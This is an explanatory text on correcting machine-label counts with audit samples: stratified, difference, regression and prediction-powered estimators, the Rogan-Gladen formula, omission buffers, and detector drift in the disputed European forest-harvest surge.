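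The same formula works after a simple random draw. The auditor then groups the checked units by machine label and weights each group by its known size in the population, which statisticians call post-stratification. Olofsson and colleagues recommend it because it is usually more precise than scaling up the raw sample. With 1,000 random checks in the million-unit example, it reduces the standard error from about 3,150 to about 2,390 without any extra checks.

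### A worked example: 18,000 hectares of mapped deforestation

Olofsson and colleagues calculate a corrected area from their invented deforestation map. The map covers 2000 to 2010 and has ten million Landsat pixels of 0.09 hectares each. In the example, three analysts inspect 640 sampled pixels on Landsat and Google Earth images. The table shows their findings, with map classes in the rows and reference classes in the columns.

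| Map class | Mapped area (ha) | Share of map | Deforestation | Forest gain | Stable forest | Stable non-forest | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deforestation | 18,000 | 2.0% | 66 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 75 |
| Forest gain | 13,500 | 1.5% | 0 | 55 | 8 | 12 | 75 |
| Stable forest | 288,000 | 32.0% | 1 | 0 | 153 | 11 | 165 |
| Stable non-forest | 580,500 | 64.5% | 2 | 1 | 9 | 313 | 325 |

The analysts deliberately over-sampled mapped deforestation, which covers only 2% of the map, so these counts do not represent the landscape. Deforestation makes up 69 of the 640 checked pixels, or 11%. Dividing each cell by the number of checks in its row and multiplying by the row's share of the map corrects for the over-sampling. The 66 correct deforestation pixels, for instance, become 66 ÷ 75 × 2.0%, or 1.76% of the map.

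| Map class | Deforestation | Forest gain | Stable forest | Stable non-forest | Share of map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deforestation | 1.76% | 0 | 0.13% | 0.11% | 2.0% |
| Forest gain | 0 | 1.10% | 0.16% | 0.24% | 1.5% |
| Stable forest | 0.19% | 0 | 29.67% | 2.13% | 32.0% |
| Stable non-forest | 0.40% | 0.20% | 1.79% | 62.12% | 64.5% |
| Estimated share | 2.35% | 1.30% | 31.75% | 64.60% | 100% |
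| Estimated area (ha) | 21,158 ± 6,158 | 11,686 ± 3,756 | 285,770 ± 15,510 | 581,386 ± 16,282 | 900,000 |

The right-hand column gives the areas according to the map, and the bottom rows give the areas according to the reference labels. The area of deforestation is 18,000 hectares on the map and 21,158 hectares according to the reference labels. This second table also gives the accuracies for deforestation. User's accuracy is 1.76 ÷ 2.0, or 88%, and producer's accuracy is 1.76 ÷ 2.35, or 75%. The raw counts would give a producer's accuracy of 66 ÷ 69, or 96%, which would wrongly suggest that the map misses almost no deforestation. For this reason, Olofsson and colleagues ask map-makers to publish the matrix in area proportions.

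The standard error of the deforested area is 34,907 pixels (the manuscript misprints it as 34,097), or about 3,140 hectares. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the margin of 6,158 hectares. The three deforested pixels found in the two stable classes add about 5,300 hectares to the estimate and account for 95% of its variance.

The interval runs from 15,000 to about 27,300 hectares, so it includes the map's 18,000 hectares. The correction is only about one standard error, so the sample doesn't establish that the map undercounts deforestation. It does provide a range that allows for the map's errors.

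A correction can also lower the mapped total, and do so more decisively. *Stratified estimation of area and accuracy*, a tutorial for the AREA2 sampling tools that run on Google Earth Engine, uses made-up reference labels for a map of Cambodia. The map shows forest loss on 6.67% of the land, which is above the corrected interval of 5.17% ± 1.20%. The ratio rule for misclassification bias agrees with this correction, since dividing the producer's accuracy of 80% by the user's accuracy of 62% implies an overcount of 29%.

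### Starting from the machine's count

The *difference estimator* keeps the machine's count and corrects it by the average error in the sample:

**estimated total = machine's count + number of units × average of (reference label − machine label) in the sample**

A positive label counts as 1 and a negative label as 0, so the correct label minus the machine's label is −1 for a commission error, +1 for an omission error and 0 when the machine is right. If 1,000 random checks find ten commission errors and one omission error, the average difference is −0.009. Multiplying by the population size gives a correction of −9,000, which reduces the machine's total of 18,900 to an estimate of 9,900. Over all possible random samples, the average difference in the sample equals the average difference in the population, so the estimate is right on average however inaccurate the machine is.

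The difference estimator's precision depends on how much the machine's errors vary. In the million-unit example, 1,000 random checks give it a standard error of about 3,290, which is larger than the 3,150 from scaling up the reference labels alone. The machine makes 10,900 mistakes in a population with only 10,000 positives, so its errors vary more from unit to unit than the reference labels do. For a rare class, the difference estimator beats the plain sample only if user's accuracy is above roughly 50%, and this machine's is 47.6%.

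The trouble is that the formula treats every flagged unit as a whole positive, when in this population a flag is worth less than half of one. The *regression estimator* gives the machine's information a weight, usually written λ (lambda):

**estimated total = scaled-up reference count + λ × (machine's count − scaled-up machine count in the sample)**

The term in brackets is the difference between the number of units the machine flagged in the whole population and the number estimated from the sample. It averages zero over all possible samples, so the estimate is right on average for any fixed weight. A weight of one gives the difference estimator, and a weight of zero gives an estimate that doesn't use the machine labels. The weight that minimises the variance is the covariance of the two kinds of label divided by the variance of the machine labels. For yes-or-no labels, this equals the share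 of positives among flagged units minus the share among unflagged units, here 0.476 − 0.001 = 0.475.

An unlucky sample shows the effect of the weight. Suppose the 1,000 random checks include 25 flagged units, when 19 would be typical. Twelve of the flagged units are positive, and so is one unflagged unit. The reference labels alone give an estimate of 13,000 positives. This is probably too high, because the sample contains too many flagged units. Scaled up, the sample overestimates the number of flagged units by 6,100. The difference estimator subtracts this entire excess and gives 6,900. The regression estimator multiplies the excess by a weight of 0.479, computed from the sample, so it subtracts only 2,922 and gives 10,078.

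Post-stratifying the same sample gives 18,900 × 12 ÷ 25 + 981,100 × 1 ÷ 975, which is also 10,078. For yes-or-no labels and a random draw, the two methods are the same calculation written differently.

The difference and regression forms are more useful when the machine gives a score instead of a label, or when the strata are not the machine's own classes. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, study randomised trials whose outcomes are texts, such as pupils' essays. A language model scores every essay, and people score a sample. They apply the difference estimator within strata, weighting the errors from each stratum by its size, and prove that the result is unbiased. Stratifying helps most when the machine's average error differs between strata, even if essays in the same stratum vary in quality. If the model scores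 long essays too high and short ones too low, length is a good basis for strata.

### Prediction-powered inference

Machine-learning researchers have also derived these formulas. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos and colleagues estimate an average by taking the mean of a large set of machine predictions and subtracting the mean error (prediction minus trusted label) over a small set. Multiplying the result by the number of units gives the difference estimator.

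In *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, Mozer (2026) traces the formula to a 1976 paper by the survey statisticians Cassel, Särndal and Wretman. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) draws the same parallel and adds that a related estimator goes back to double sampling, in which researchers take a cheap measurement on many units and an expensive one on a few of them.

*PPI++* (2023), by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, introduced the tuned version, which adds the weight λ and chooses it from the data. The result is the regression estimator. The tuning is meant to avoid the loss described above, where a plain correction does worse than the reference sample alone.

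The two traditions differ in what they treat as random. A survey statistician treats the list of units as fixed, so the machine's count has no sampling error. Prediction-powered inference usually treats the machine-labelled units as a sample from something larger, such as all future conversations, and adds a term for the variation in the machine's average. This term hardly matters with a million machine labels, but it matters more when the machine has labelled only a few times as many units as people have.

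*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* explains that survey statisticians have concentrated on means and totals, while most papers on prediction-powered inference, which is newer, also cover regression coefficients and other quantities. Mozer thinks machine-learning researchers could in turn borrow the survey literature's theory of allocation and its diagnostic checks.

### Results for deforestation and maize

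Angelopoulos and colleagues test their method on deforestation in the Amazon between 2000 and 2015, using 1,596 parcels of land with trusted labels. In each of 100 trials, they keep the labels of a random subset, hide the rest, and estimate the share of all the parcels that lost forest. The interval computed from the satellite predictions alone is narrow and misses the true share. The prediction-powered interval contains the true share and is narrower than the interval computed from the labelled parcels alone. Rejecting the hypothesis that there was no deforestation takes 21 labels with their method, compared with 35 without the predictions.

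That is a saving of 40%. The question was an easy one, though, since nobody doubts that the Amazon lost some forest. *PPI++* reanalyzes these data and finds that the tuned and plain versions give almost identical results, because the predictions are very accurate and the best weight is close to one.

Lu, Bates and Wang (2024) measure a map's value in reference labels in *Quantifying uncertainty in area and regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps*, an earlier version of the paper whose maize experiment showed how a biased map gives narrow intervals around the wrong share. In the same experiment, they take the US Cropland Data Layer for Iowa as the truth, draw 100 points as reference labels, and degrade a copy of the map by relabelling some of its points at random. They then calculate the effective sample size, which is the number of reference points that would give an equally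 narrow interval without a map. The 100 points have an effective sample size of nearly 600 when combined with a map that is 96% accurate, about 120 when the map is 73% accurate, and exactly 100 when it is pure noise.

For the Amazon, Lu and colleagues use 1,386 reference points and a NASA forest cover map of 4.4 billion pixels. They count a pixel as deforested if its tree cover fell by at least 25 percentage points. Every method estimates that between 5% and 6% of the Brazilian Amazon was deforested. With tuned prediction-powered inference, the points give the precision of 1.8 times as many points used without the map. The stratified formula, applied to the same random sample, gives a nearly equal factor of 1.9, as the algebra predicts. Drawing the points by strata raises the factor to about 2.4, partly because another team had already designed a good map with seven strata for studying forest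 disturbance.

These gains may be slightly overstated, because Lu and colleagues chose the 25-point threshold by comparing the map with the same reference points. The effect is probably small, since they set only one threshold and had 1,386 points. The uncorrected map estimate falls inside all the other intervals, whereas the uncorrected predictions of Angelopoulos and colleagues missed the true value for the same forest and years. Both teams needed reference labels to find out whether their uncorrected results were off.

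Lu and colleagues mistakenly write that the prediction-powered interval is narrower than the plain interval for any map that correlates positively with the truth. This is true of the tuned version, which their software uses, but not of the untuned version. In the million-unit example, the machine labels have a correlation of 0.65 with the truth, and the untuned correction still widens the interval.

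A drawback of strata is that the auditor has to choose them before drawing the sample. When Lu and colleagues reuse the deforestation points to study how forest loss relates to elevation and distance from rivers, the stratified sample does worse than a plain random one. Prediction-powered inference avoids this drawback because the analyst can choose the map after the labels have been collected.

The reuse also shows that a map can give a good total and still misrepresent a relationship. In the map alone, deforestation has no connection with slope, but all the methods that use reference labels show clearly less deforestation on steeper ground. The map's errors evidently vary with slope, and they cancel in the total but not in the comparison between slopes.

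### Clustered errors and unequal draws

Map errors tend to cluster. A classifier that mistakes one plantation for forest probably makes the same mistake across the whole valley. In *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations*, Shirota (2026) finds that this clustering does not undermine the correction for a total, as long as the auditor weights each sampled error according to the unit's known inclusion probability.

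Estimates can be wrong when some units were more likely to be labelled than others and the analyst ignores those probabilities. Shirota shows that reweighting such a sample to match the population on known features, such as location, can correct the estimated average but leave a regression slope wrong. In a simulation designed to expose the problem, with about 400 labels on a grid of 16,641 points, nominal 95% intervals contained the true average in 95% of cases but the true slope in only 26%. Coverage of the slope rose to 95% when the weights were designed for it or when the analysis used the actual labelling probabilities.

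A second test uses 2,665 sites in Estonia where the European Union's land survey recorded whether there was woodland. Shirota pairs these records with a satellite map of tree cover, hides most of the records, and tries to recover the trend in woodland from west to east. The chance of keeping a label depends on the map class and the location. With a common form of reweighting, the intervals contained the true trend in 93% of trials at 100 labels, 90% at 250 and 86% at 500. The percentage fell because, with more labels, the intervals narrowed around a slightly wrong value.

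No single remedy was clearly best in the Estonian results. Weights aimed at the slope reached 95% with 250 labels, but some simpler methods did as well, including one that balanced the sample on the map class alone and reached 96%. A record of each unit's inclusion probability removes this bias. The record is worth keeping even if the auditor only wants a total, since somebody may later use the same labels to check whether a problem is more common in long conversations than in short ones.

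### Borrowed error rates: the Rogan-Gladen estimator

The rule for misclassification bias gives the counted share from the true share and the machine's error rates. Solving it for the true share gives the estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

**true share = (counted share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

The numerator subtracts the share the machine would flag if there were no positives. Dividing by the denominator scales up what is left, because the machine finds only some of the positives. In the million-unit example, this is (0.0189 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0089 ÷ 0.89, which is exactly 1%, or 10,000 units.

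The estimator comes from medicine, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. A laboratory can measure the test's sensitivity and specificity once, on people whose condition is known, and researchers can then use those figures in any town. The stratified, difference and regression estimators cannot work this way because each needs a reference sample from the population being counted. Reusing the figures makes some sense, since sensitivity and specificity, unlike user's accuracy, do not change merely because the disease becomes more common.

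But the two rates can change for other reasons, and the formula cannot detect this. Suppose specificity in the example falls from 99% to 98.5% because users have started writing about a new topic that the machine often misclassifies. The machine now wrongly flags 14,850 units instead of 9,900, and its count rises to 23,850. An auditor who still assumes 99% computes (0.02385 − 0.01) ÷ 0.89 and reports a corrected total of about 15,600, although the true number is still 10,000. An auditor with a fresh stratified sample would find that only 38% of the flagged units were positive, and the estimate would remain centred on 10,000.

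| Actual error rates | Machine's count | Total corrected with the old rates |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged: sensitivity 90%, specificity 99% | 18,900 | 10,000 |
| Specificity falls to 98.5% | 23,850 | 15,600 |
| Specificity rises to 99.5% | 13,950 | 4,400 |
| Specificity rises to 99.95% | 9,495 | −600 |
| Sensitivity falls to 80% | 17,900 | 8,900 |

For a rare class, the corrected total depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity. An unnoticed drop of half a percentage point in specificity inflates the total by 56%, while an unnoticed drop of ten points in sensitivity lowers it by only 11%. Unnoticed improvements distort the total as much as unnoticed failures. If the developer removes almost all the false positives and nobody updates the correction, the formula returns a negative number of units.

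Even if specificity never changes, measuring it accurately enough takes many labels. To know a specificity of 99% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, the laboratory needs about 9,900 reference labels on true negatives. That uncertainty alone adds a standard error of about 1,100 to the corrected total. A simple random sample of 9,900 units from the population itself would give a standard error of 1,000 without the machine or rates measured elsewhere. The laboratory's labels are worth collecting only if people reuse them for many totals, and the risk that the rates have changed grows with every reuse.

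### Which estimator varies least

An auditor can also estimate sensitivity and specificity from a random sample of the population being counted. The Rogan-Gladen estimator then doesn't rely on error rates measured elsewhere, and it can be compared fairly with the other methods. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method for yes-or-no labels in this setting. It proves that in large samples plain prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen, unless the machine is perfect. Optimally tuned PPI++ has the smallest variance that any well-behaved method can reach without further information about the units.

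Putting the million-unit example into their formulas gives the first, second and fourth rows of this table. The others come from ordinary sampling theory.

| Method | Standard error with 1,000 reference labels | Labels needed for a standard error of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, rates from the same random sample | 3,680 | 13,500 |
| Difference estimator (plain prediction-powered inference) | 3,290 | 10,800 |
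| Random sample alone, no machine | 3,150 | 9,900 |
| Regression estimator (tuned PPI++) | 2,390 | 5,710 |
| Stratified estimator, Neyman allocation | 1,290 | 1,660 |

The proved order does not cover the estimate from the sample alone, which here beats two of the methods that use the machine. In the table, moving from the worst correction to the best cuts the labels needed by more than half, and drawing the sample by strata as well cuts them by another 70%.

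Rogan-Gladen does badly because it uses the sample only to estimate the error rates. It does not use the share of positive units in the sample, which is direct evidence about the total when the sample is random. Chen and colleagues show that a maximum likelihood estimate, which fits the true share and both error rates to all the labels at once, uses this evidence and matches tuned PPI++ in large samples.

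Their simulations agree with the theory. With 2,000 units and between 1% and 10% of them labelled, tuned PPI++ gave intervals typically 35 to 55% narrower than the plain version did. With around 20 labels, Rogan-Gladen was also noticeably biased, because it divides by a quantity that can barely be estimated from so few labels. An auditor who already has a random reference sample therefore has little reason to use Rogan-Gladen.

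A single weight is enough for yes-or-no labels but not always for ratings. If a machine grades answers from one to three, the step from two to three may reflect a much larger change in the true value than the step from one to two. Chen and colleagues simulate this case and find that all the corrected methods give valid intervals. Estimating the average true value separately at each rating, or fitting a flexible curve, gives the narrowest ones.

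### When a correction is not worth having

With a random sample and the best weight, using the machine's output reduces the number of labels needed by a share equal to the square of its correlation with the truth. In the million-unit example, the correlation is 0.65 and the saving is 42%. At a correlation of 0.3, the saving would be only 9%, and the plain difference estimator would need more labels than the reference sample alone. An auditor might then reasonably prefer to use just the reference sample, which is easier to explain and check.

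The Rogan-Gladen estimator is undefined when sensitivity and specificity add up to one, because the denominator of its formula is then zero. A machine with a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 70%, for example, flags 30% of the positives and 30% of everything else, so its count is the same whatever the true number is. Near that point the formula magnifies every error. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, the denominator is 0.2, and an error of one percentage point in the counted share becomes five points in the result. If half the population is positive, the auditor would then need 24 times as many labels as without the machine. With the same machine, tuned PPI++ would just gain very little, because its weight shrinks towards zero.

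If the auditor draws only 50 random units from the million, there is a 58% chance that the machine labelled all of them correctly. The difference estimator then returns the uncorrected 18,900 with an estimated standard error of zero. Even on average, correcting the total from a small sample can make it less accurate. The regression estimator needs about 70 units before its standard error falls below the bias of 8,900, and the difference estimator needs about 140. The auditor cannot apply these thresholds because they depend on the size of the bias, which is unknown before the check.

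An auditor with fifty checks can still estimate a minimum for the total. Using them all on flagged units gives an estimate of how many of the 18,900 are truly positive, roughly 9,000 ± 2,600. Positives that the machine missed can only add to that number.

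## Rare cases missed in the largest stratum

In the million-unit example, the machine missed 1,000 positives, all among the 981,100 units it left unflagged. That is about one unit in 981, so an auditor who checks 500 of them at random will find about 0.5 missed positives on average. Each one found represents 981,100 ÷ 500 units, so it adds about 1,960 to the estimate. The table shows the likely outcomes, assuming the flagged stratum contributes exactly 9,000.

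| Missed positives found in 500 checks | Chance | Estimated total | 95% upper bound on missed positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 9,000 | 5,900 |
| 1 | 31% | 11,000 | 9,300 |
| 2 | 8% | 12,900 | 12,300 |

The estimates still average 10,000 over many audits, but the usual standard error is much too small when the auditor finds no positives in the largest stratum. The formula uses the sample's share of positives, which is then zero, so the stratum appears to contribute no uncertainty. With another 500 checks on flagged units, the auditor would typically report 9,000 ± 830, a range that excludes the true total. Over many such audits, the nominal 95% interval would contain the true total only about 61% of the time.

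Finding one case causes the opposite problem. *Land change and carbon dynamics in the Colombian Amazon* (Arévalo Orduz, 2019) estimated how much forest became pasture in each two-year period, using 1,050 checks per period. Land mapped as stable forest covered about 86% of the region but received only 400 of the checks, so each of those checks represented about 0.22% of the region. For 2001–2003, one of them found a conversion that the map had missed. By comparison, 31 of the 50 checks on land mapped as newly converted confirmed the conversion, and together they represented only 0.077% of the region. The resulting confidence interval included zero, even though the sample contained more than forty confirmed conversions.

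### What finding none allows one to say

An auditor who finds no missed positives can still put an upper limit on their number. If a share p of the unflagged units is positive, the chance that n random checks all come back negative is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the share at which this chance falls to 5%:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost −3. With 500 checks, the bound is 0.6%, or about 5,900 missed positives among the 981,100 unflagged units. The auditor can therefore say that the machine probably missed fewer than 5,900, which is a much weaker claim than that it missed none. Lowering the bound to 1,000 would take about 2,940 checks, none of which finds a missed positive. If the machine had missed 1,000, a sample of that size would include none of them only one time in twenty.

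Tyukavina and colleagues likewise warn that finding no errors in a sample is not strong evidence that the map has none. For 100 clean checks, their protocol uses a different method and gives an upper bound of 2.3%, while the formula above gives 3%. The larger figure is safer, because if the true share of errors were 2.3%, 100 checks would still find none almost 10% of the time.

### Why checking flagged units cannot reveal omissions

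The unflagged stratum takes so many checks that auditors may want to skip it. On the support forum of Open Foris, a set of free land-monitoring tools, MaartenStevens (2020) asked whether the validation of a change map could leave out the area mapped as unchanged, which was 89% of the total. The reply gave an invented example with 10,000 hectares mapped as change and 990,000 as no change. The map is correct at 90 of the 100 places checked in the area mapped as change. In the area mapped as no change, 1,000 checks find ten places that changed, and each represents 990 hectares. The map has therefore missed about 9,900 hectares of change, more than the 9,000 it got right.

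More checks on the mapped change would not have helped, because an omission error is by definition unflagged.

Online platforms have the same difficulty when they report the accuracy of their automated moderation. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that a platform can estimate precision from a random sample of the posts its system flagged, but that estimating recall requires searching the posts that stayed up. It gives one missed violation in 1,000 posts as a typical rate. A platform would have to check about 25,000 random posts to estimate that rate with a standard error of one-fifth of its value.

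### A buffer around the mapped change

The weight of an omission error depends on the size of its stratum and the number of checks there. Auditors can reduce this weight by splitting the stratum so that most omissions fall into a small part, which they then sample heavily. Olofsson, Arévalo and colleagues (2020) discuss this remedy in *Mitigating the effects of omission errors on area and area change estimates* for countries seeking payments for reducing deforestation. A few omissions in a large area of intact forest can widen the confidence interval so much that a country cannot show a reduction and may lose the payment.

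The usual choice is a *buffer stratum*, a strip of land around the mapped change. Olofsson (2025) explains in *Accuracy and Area Estimation* that omissions of change typically occur near mapped change and are unlikely in forest far from it. One reason is that pixels on the edge of a clearing are often mixed and easy to misclassify. Tyukavina and colleagues suggest buffer strata for estimating the area of any relatively rare class, not only deforestation.

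In the million-unit example, suppose that 50,000 of the unflagged units lie close to flagged ones and contain 800 of the 1,000 missed positives. If the auditor allocates 1,000 checks by Neyman's rule, putting these units in their own stratum lowers the standard error of the total from 1,290 to about 930. Without the separate stratum, the auditor would need almost twice as many checks for that precision. If the missed positives are spread evenly instead, the same allocation raises the standard error to about 1,480. The estimate is unbiased either way, so a wrong guess about where the missed positives lie only makes it less precise.

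Tyukavina and colleagues' protocol includes a forest loss example from Nepal with two buffers, one inside the other. The first three columns of the table come from their pilot sample, and the last two are derived from it.

| Stratum | Share of Nepal | Loss found in 100 checks | Estimated loss, as share of Nepal | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped loss | 1.6% | 85 | 1.40% | 1% |
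| Mapped gain | 2.5% | 10 | 0.25% | 2% |
| One-pixel buffer around loss and gain | 6.6% | 5 | 0.33% | 6% |
| Outer ten pixels of stable forest | 24.9% | 2 | 0.50% | 33% |
| Core of stable forest | 17.9% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Stable non-forest | 46.5% | 1 | 0.46% | 59% |

More than half of the estimated loss lies outside the area mapped as loss. Among the strata not mapped as change, missed loss is most common per hectare in the one-pixel buffer, but the outer forest and the non-forest land are much larger and together contain about three times as much. Three cases of missed loss found in these two strata account for 92% of the estimate's variance. In the core forest, 100 checks found no loss, but that result is compatible with loss on up to 3% of the stratum, or about 0.5% of the country.

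### How well the buffer worked in Colombia

Arévalo Orduz drew a buffer stratum less than 90 metres (three Landsat pixels) wide and gave it 50 checks in each period. The table shows the standard error of the area converted from forest to pasture, in thousands of hectares.

| Period | Without buffer | With buffer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2003 | 316 | 104 | 67% |
| 2003–2005 | 355 | 53 | 85% |
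| 2005–2007 | 327 | 7 | 98% |
| 2007–2009 | 272 | 10 | 96% |
| 2009–2011 | 223 | 103 | 54% |
| 2011–2013 | 285 | 10 | 96% |
| 2013–2015 | 255 | 15 | 94% |

These reductions probably overstate the benefit. To get the figures without a buffer, Arévalo Orduz merged the 50 buffer checks with the 400 forest checks and treated them as one sample of the combined area. But the 50 checks came from a narrow strip with many omissions, so merging them exaggerates how common omissions were in the combined area. In 2001–2003, 11 of the 50 were missed conversions. If 450 checks had been drawn evenly across the forest and the strip, only about one would have landed in the strip. The standard error, calculated from the thesis's area estimates, would then have been about 0.22% of the region, almost the same as with the buffer.

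The buffer helped so little in that period because of the one conversion found outside it. The standard error for 2009–2011 was nearly identical, which suggests that another single omission in the forest had the same effect. That period's confidence interval also included zero.

The very small standard errors in four of the other periods also call for caution. They are that small only because none of the 400 forest checks found a missed conversion, which makes the forest's contribution to the standard error zero. By the rule of three, omissions could still cover up to 0.75% of the forest, or about 0.65% of the region. That is more than twice the deforestation that Arévalo Orduz estimated for 2013–2015. The buffer's large gain in precision is real if the distant forest contains almost no omissions, but 400 checks are too few to establish that.

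A wider buffer would catch more omissions, but it would also have a larger weight and need more checks. The thesis and the 2020 paper both call for more research on buffer design. *Improved area estimation technique based on the stratification of forest*, a conference abstract about the same reporting problem, describes spatial buffers as "useful, but not always successful".

### Strata from confidence scores or a second classifier

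That abstract proposes a "statistical buffer" based on each pixel's estimated probability of change rather than its distance from mapped change. Pixels that the map labels stable but that have a fairly high probability of change form a separate stratum. The method also works for units without a location, such as conversations. In the million-unit example, the 50,000 unflagged units with the highest scores could serve as the buffer. If they contained 800 of the missed positives, the standard error would again be about 930.

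The assumption is that the classifier came close to flagging the positives it missed. This is reasonable for borderline cases, but a classifier may give a very low score to a kind of positive missing from its training data. Such cases stay in the largest stratum with their full weight.

Arévalo Orduz calculated a more specific score, the probability that the map had missed a change, by testing whether a pixel's series of satellite measurements contains a break that the original program didn't detect. These probabilities were highest along the deforestation frontier, where clearings are small and cloud-free images are scarce. An auditor could sample such places more heavily, but the test uses the same images as the map, so it can also miss a clearing that clouds hid.

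A second classifier can also provide strata if the auditor puts the units that only it flags into their own stratum. If it has the same error rates as the first classifier but makes its mistakes independently, it flags 900 of the 1,000 missed positives, along with about 9,800 negatives, and the standard error with 1,000 checks falls from 1,290 to about 700. If it makes mostly the same mistakes as the first and flags only 200 of the missed positives, the standard error is about 1,220, which hardly justifies the extra work. Two models trained on the same data may well be closer to the second case.

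Stratifying by a separate map can work well, as it did for the Amazon deforestation points that Lu and colleagues reused. *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps* attributes part of the precision to the low variation in deforestation status within each stratum of that map.

### More checks, or unequal chances

Checking more units requires no assumption about where the omissions lie, but halving the standard error takes four times as many checks. Arévalo Orduz planned for a margin of error of 60% of the mapped area of conversion, which required 1,050 checks. A margin of 25% would have required almost 6,000.

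A simple random sample also puts more of its checks in the largest stratum, because it spreads them roughly in proportion to the size of each stratum. Arévalo Orduz estimated that simple random sampling would have given standard errors twice as large on average as those of the stratified design, but smaller in two of the seven periods. Stratifying by the map therefore helped overall, even though an occasional omission greatly increased the standard error.

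Auditors can also give each unit its own chance of selection, higher for units that seem more likely to be errors, and then weight each result to correct for the unequal chances. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) uses this method to count false positives among a vast number of negative pairs, where a small random sample might contain none and give an estimate of zero.

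The same method works for omissions, but the best selection chances depend on how likely each unit is to be positive, which is what the auditor is trying to find out. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) notes that an established version of the method uses the model's scores as these probabilities. This assumes the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, about 10% of the units with a score of 0.1 are positive. Neural networks' scores are often not calibrated, particularly for rare categories.

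Poor scores do not bias the estimated total as long as every unit has a known, non-zero chance of selection, but they can make it extremely unstable. If a missed positive's low score gives it a 1 in 20,000 chance of selection, finding it adds 20,000 to the estimate, twice the true total. The auditor can limit this risk by setting a minimum chance of selection. If the auditor chooses 250 of the 500 unflagged checks by simple random sampling and uses the scores only for the other 250, every unflagged unit has at least about a 1 in 3,900 chance, and no single find can add more than about 3,900.

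## A detector that changes over time: the reported surge in European forest harvest

Comparing totals from different years adds another risk, because the detector may have changed in between. Suppose a country's foresters cut 1,000 square kilometres of forest every year and a mapping program detects 60% of it. The map shows 600 square kilometres a year. If the developers improve the program so that it detects 80%, the map shows 800. The harvest on the map has grown by a third, although the foresters cut as much as before.

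*Detector drift* is a change over time in a machine's error rates. Possible causes include a new version of the program, a better sensor, or a change in the material it examines, such as a new topic in chatbot conversations. *Assessing Trends in Tree Cover Loss Over 20 Years of Data* (Weisse and Potapov, 2021) compares such drift to the way COVID-19 case numbers became more complete as testing spread.

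False positives can drift as well, and for a rare class they often matter more. In the million-unit example, raising sensitivity from 60% to 80% increases the count by only 13%, while the fall in specificity from 99% to 98.5% considered earlier increases it by 26%. The ratio of producer's to user's accuracy captures both effects, since it equals the counted total divided by the true one. When that ratio changes, the count and the true total grow at different rates:

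**growth in the count = real growth × ratio in the later period ÷ ratio in the earlier period**

Growth here is a multiple, so an increase of a third is 1.33.

### The reported surge

In a 2020 study of 26 EU countries, Ceccherini, Duveiller and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, reported a sudden rise in logging from 2016 onwards. The study, *Abrupt Increase in Forest Harvested Area over Europe After 2015*, appeared in *Nature*. According to the Commission's policy brief *Recent and abrupt increase in forest harvesting in Europe*, harvested area was 49% higher in 2016–2018 than in 2011–2015, and harvested biomass was 69% higher. The *Nature* article reported that harvested area rose by 54% in Finland and 36% in Sweden.

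The data came from the Global Forest Change map, which a University of Maryland laboratory produces and updates every year. The laboratory's program uses Landsat satellite images to assign each 30-metre pixel either a year of tree cover loss or no loss. *Caveats to the 2016 Tree Cover Loss Data, Explained*, from Global Forest Watch, the website that publishes the map, defines loss as the removal of at least half the tree cover in a pixel. The cause can be a fire, a storm or ordinary logging in a forest that will grow back. The JRC team counted the loss pixels, removed the losses it attributed to fires and storms, and treated the rest as harvest. It then used a separate biomass map to estimate how much wood had stood in the harvested areas.

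The result mattered politically because the EU relies on its forests to absorb carbon. The JRC team warned that harvesting at the new rate could hamper the EU's climate plans. According to Science Norway's *Has there really been a recent increase in logging*, the EU considered banning clear-cutting in a leaked draft of its forest strategy. Clear-cutting, in which loggers fell nearly all the trees in a stand at once, is common in the Nordic countries.

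Foresters there had not noticed such a surge. Wernick, Ciais and colleagues (2021) point out in *Quantifying forest change in the European Union* that Sweden and Finland accounted for more than half of the reported increase in harvest volume, while national data from the two countries showed a rise of only 10–11%.

### A more sensitive program

*Concerns about reported harvests in European forests* (Palahí, Valbuena and colleagues, 2021) traces much of the surge to the map itself. The map's makers started using better satellite images in 2013 and made the program considerably more sensitive in 2015. Peter Potapov, one of the 33 researchers who wrote the paper, helps to produce the map. The paper also reports similar jumps after 2015 in the map's figures for temperate forests in Asia and North America, where EU policy could hardly be the cause.

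Greater sensitivity can inflate the harvest totals for later years in two ways. The new program finds more of the current year's logging, and it may also find older clearings that the previous version missed and date them to the current year. The JRC team had checked its original results for false positives but not for missed logging, so it could not have noticed either effect.

Ceccherini, Duveiller and colleagues (2021), in *Reply to Wernick, I. K. et al.; Palahí, M. et al*, accepted that the jump in the map was partly artificial but doubted that the program explained most of it. They argued that a more sensitive program should raise the figures everywhere, yet only 10 of the 26 countries had a statistically significant increase. Mapped loss from forestry had risen by 59% in the EU, but by an average of only about 15% in Canada, China, Russia and the United States.

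Breidenbach, Ellison and colleagues, in *Harvested area did not increase abruptly* (2022), answer that the program is non-linear, so an update can change the results in one region but not another. Weisse and Potapov confirm that the improvements mattered more in some places. The old program already worked well in the Brazilian Amazon and Indonesia, where large clearings dominate, while the newer data pick up more selective logging in the temperate forests of Europe and North America. An uneven jump is therefore weak evidence of a real surge, although neither group explains why the effect would be so much larger in the EU than in Canada or the United States.

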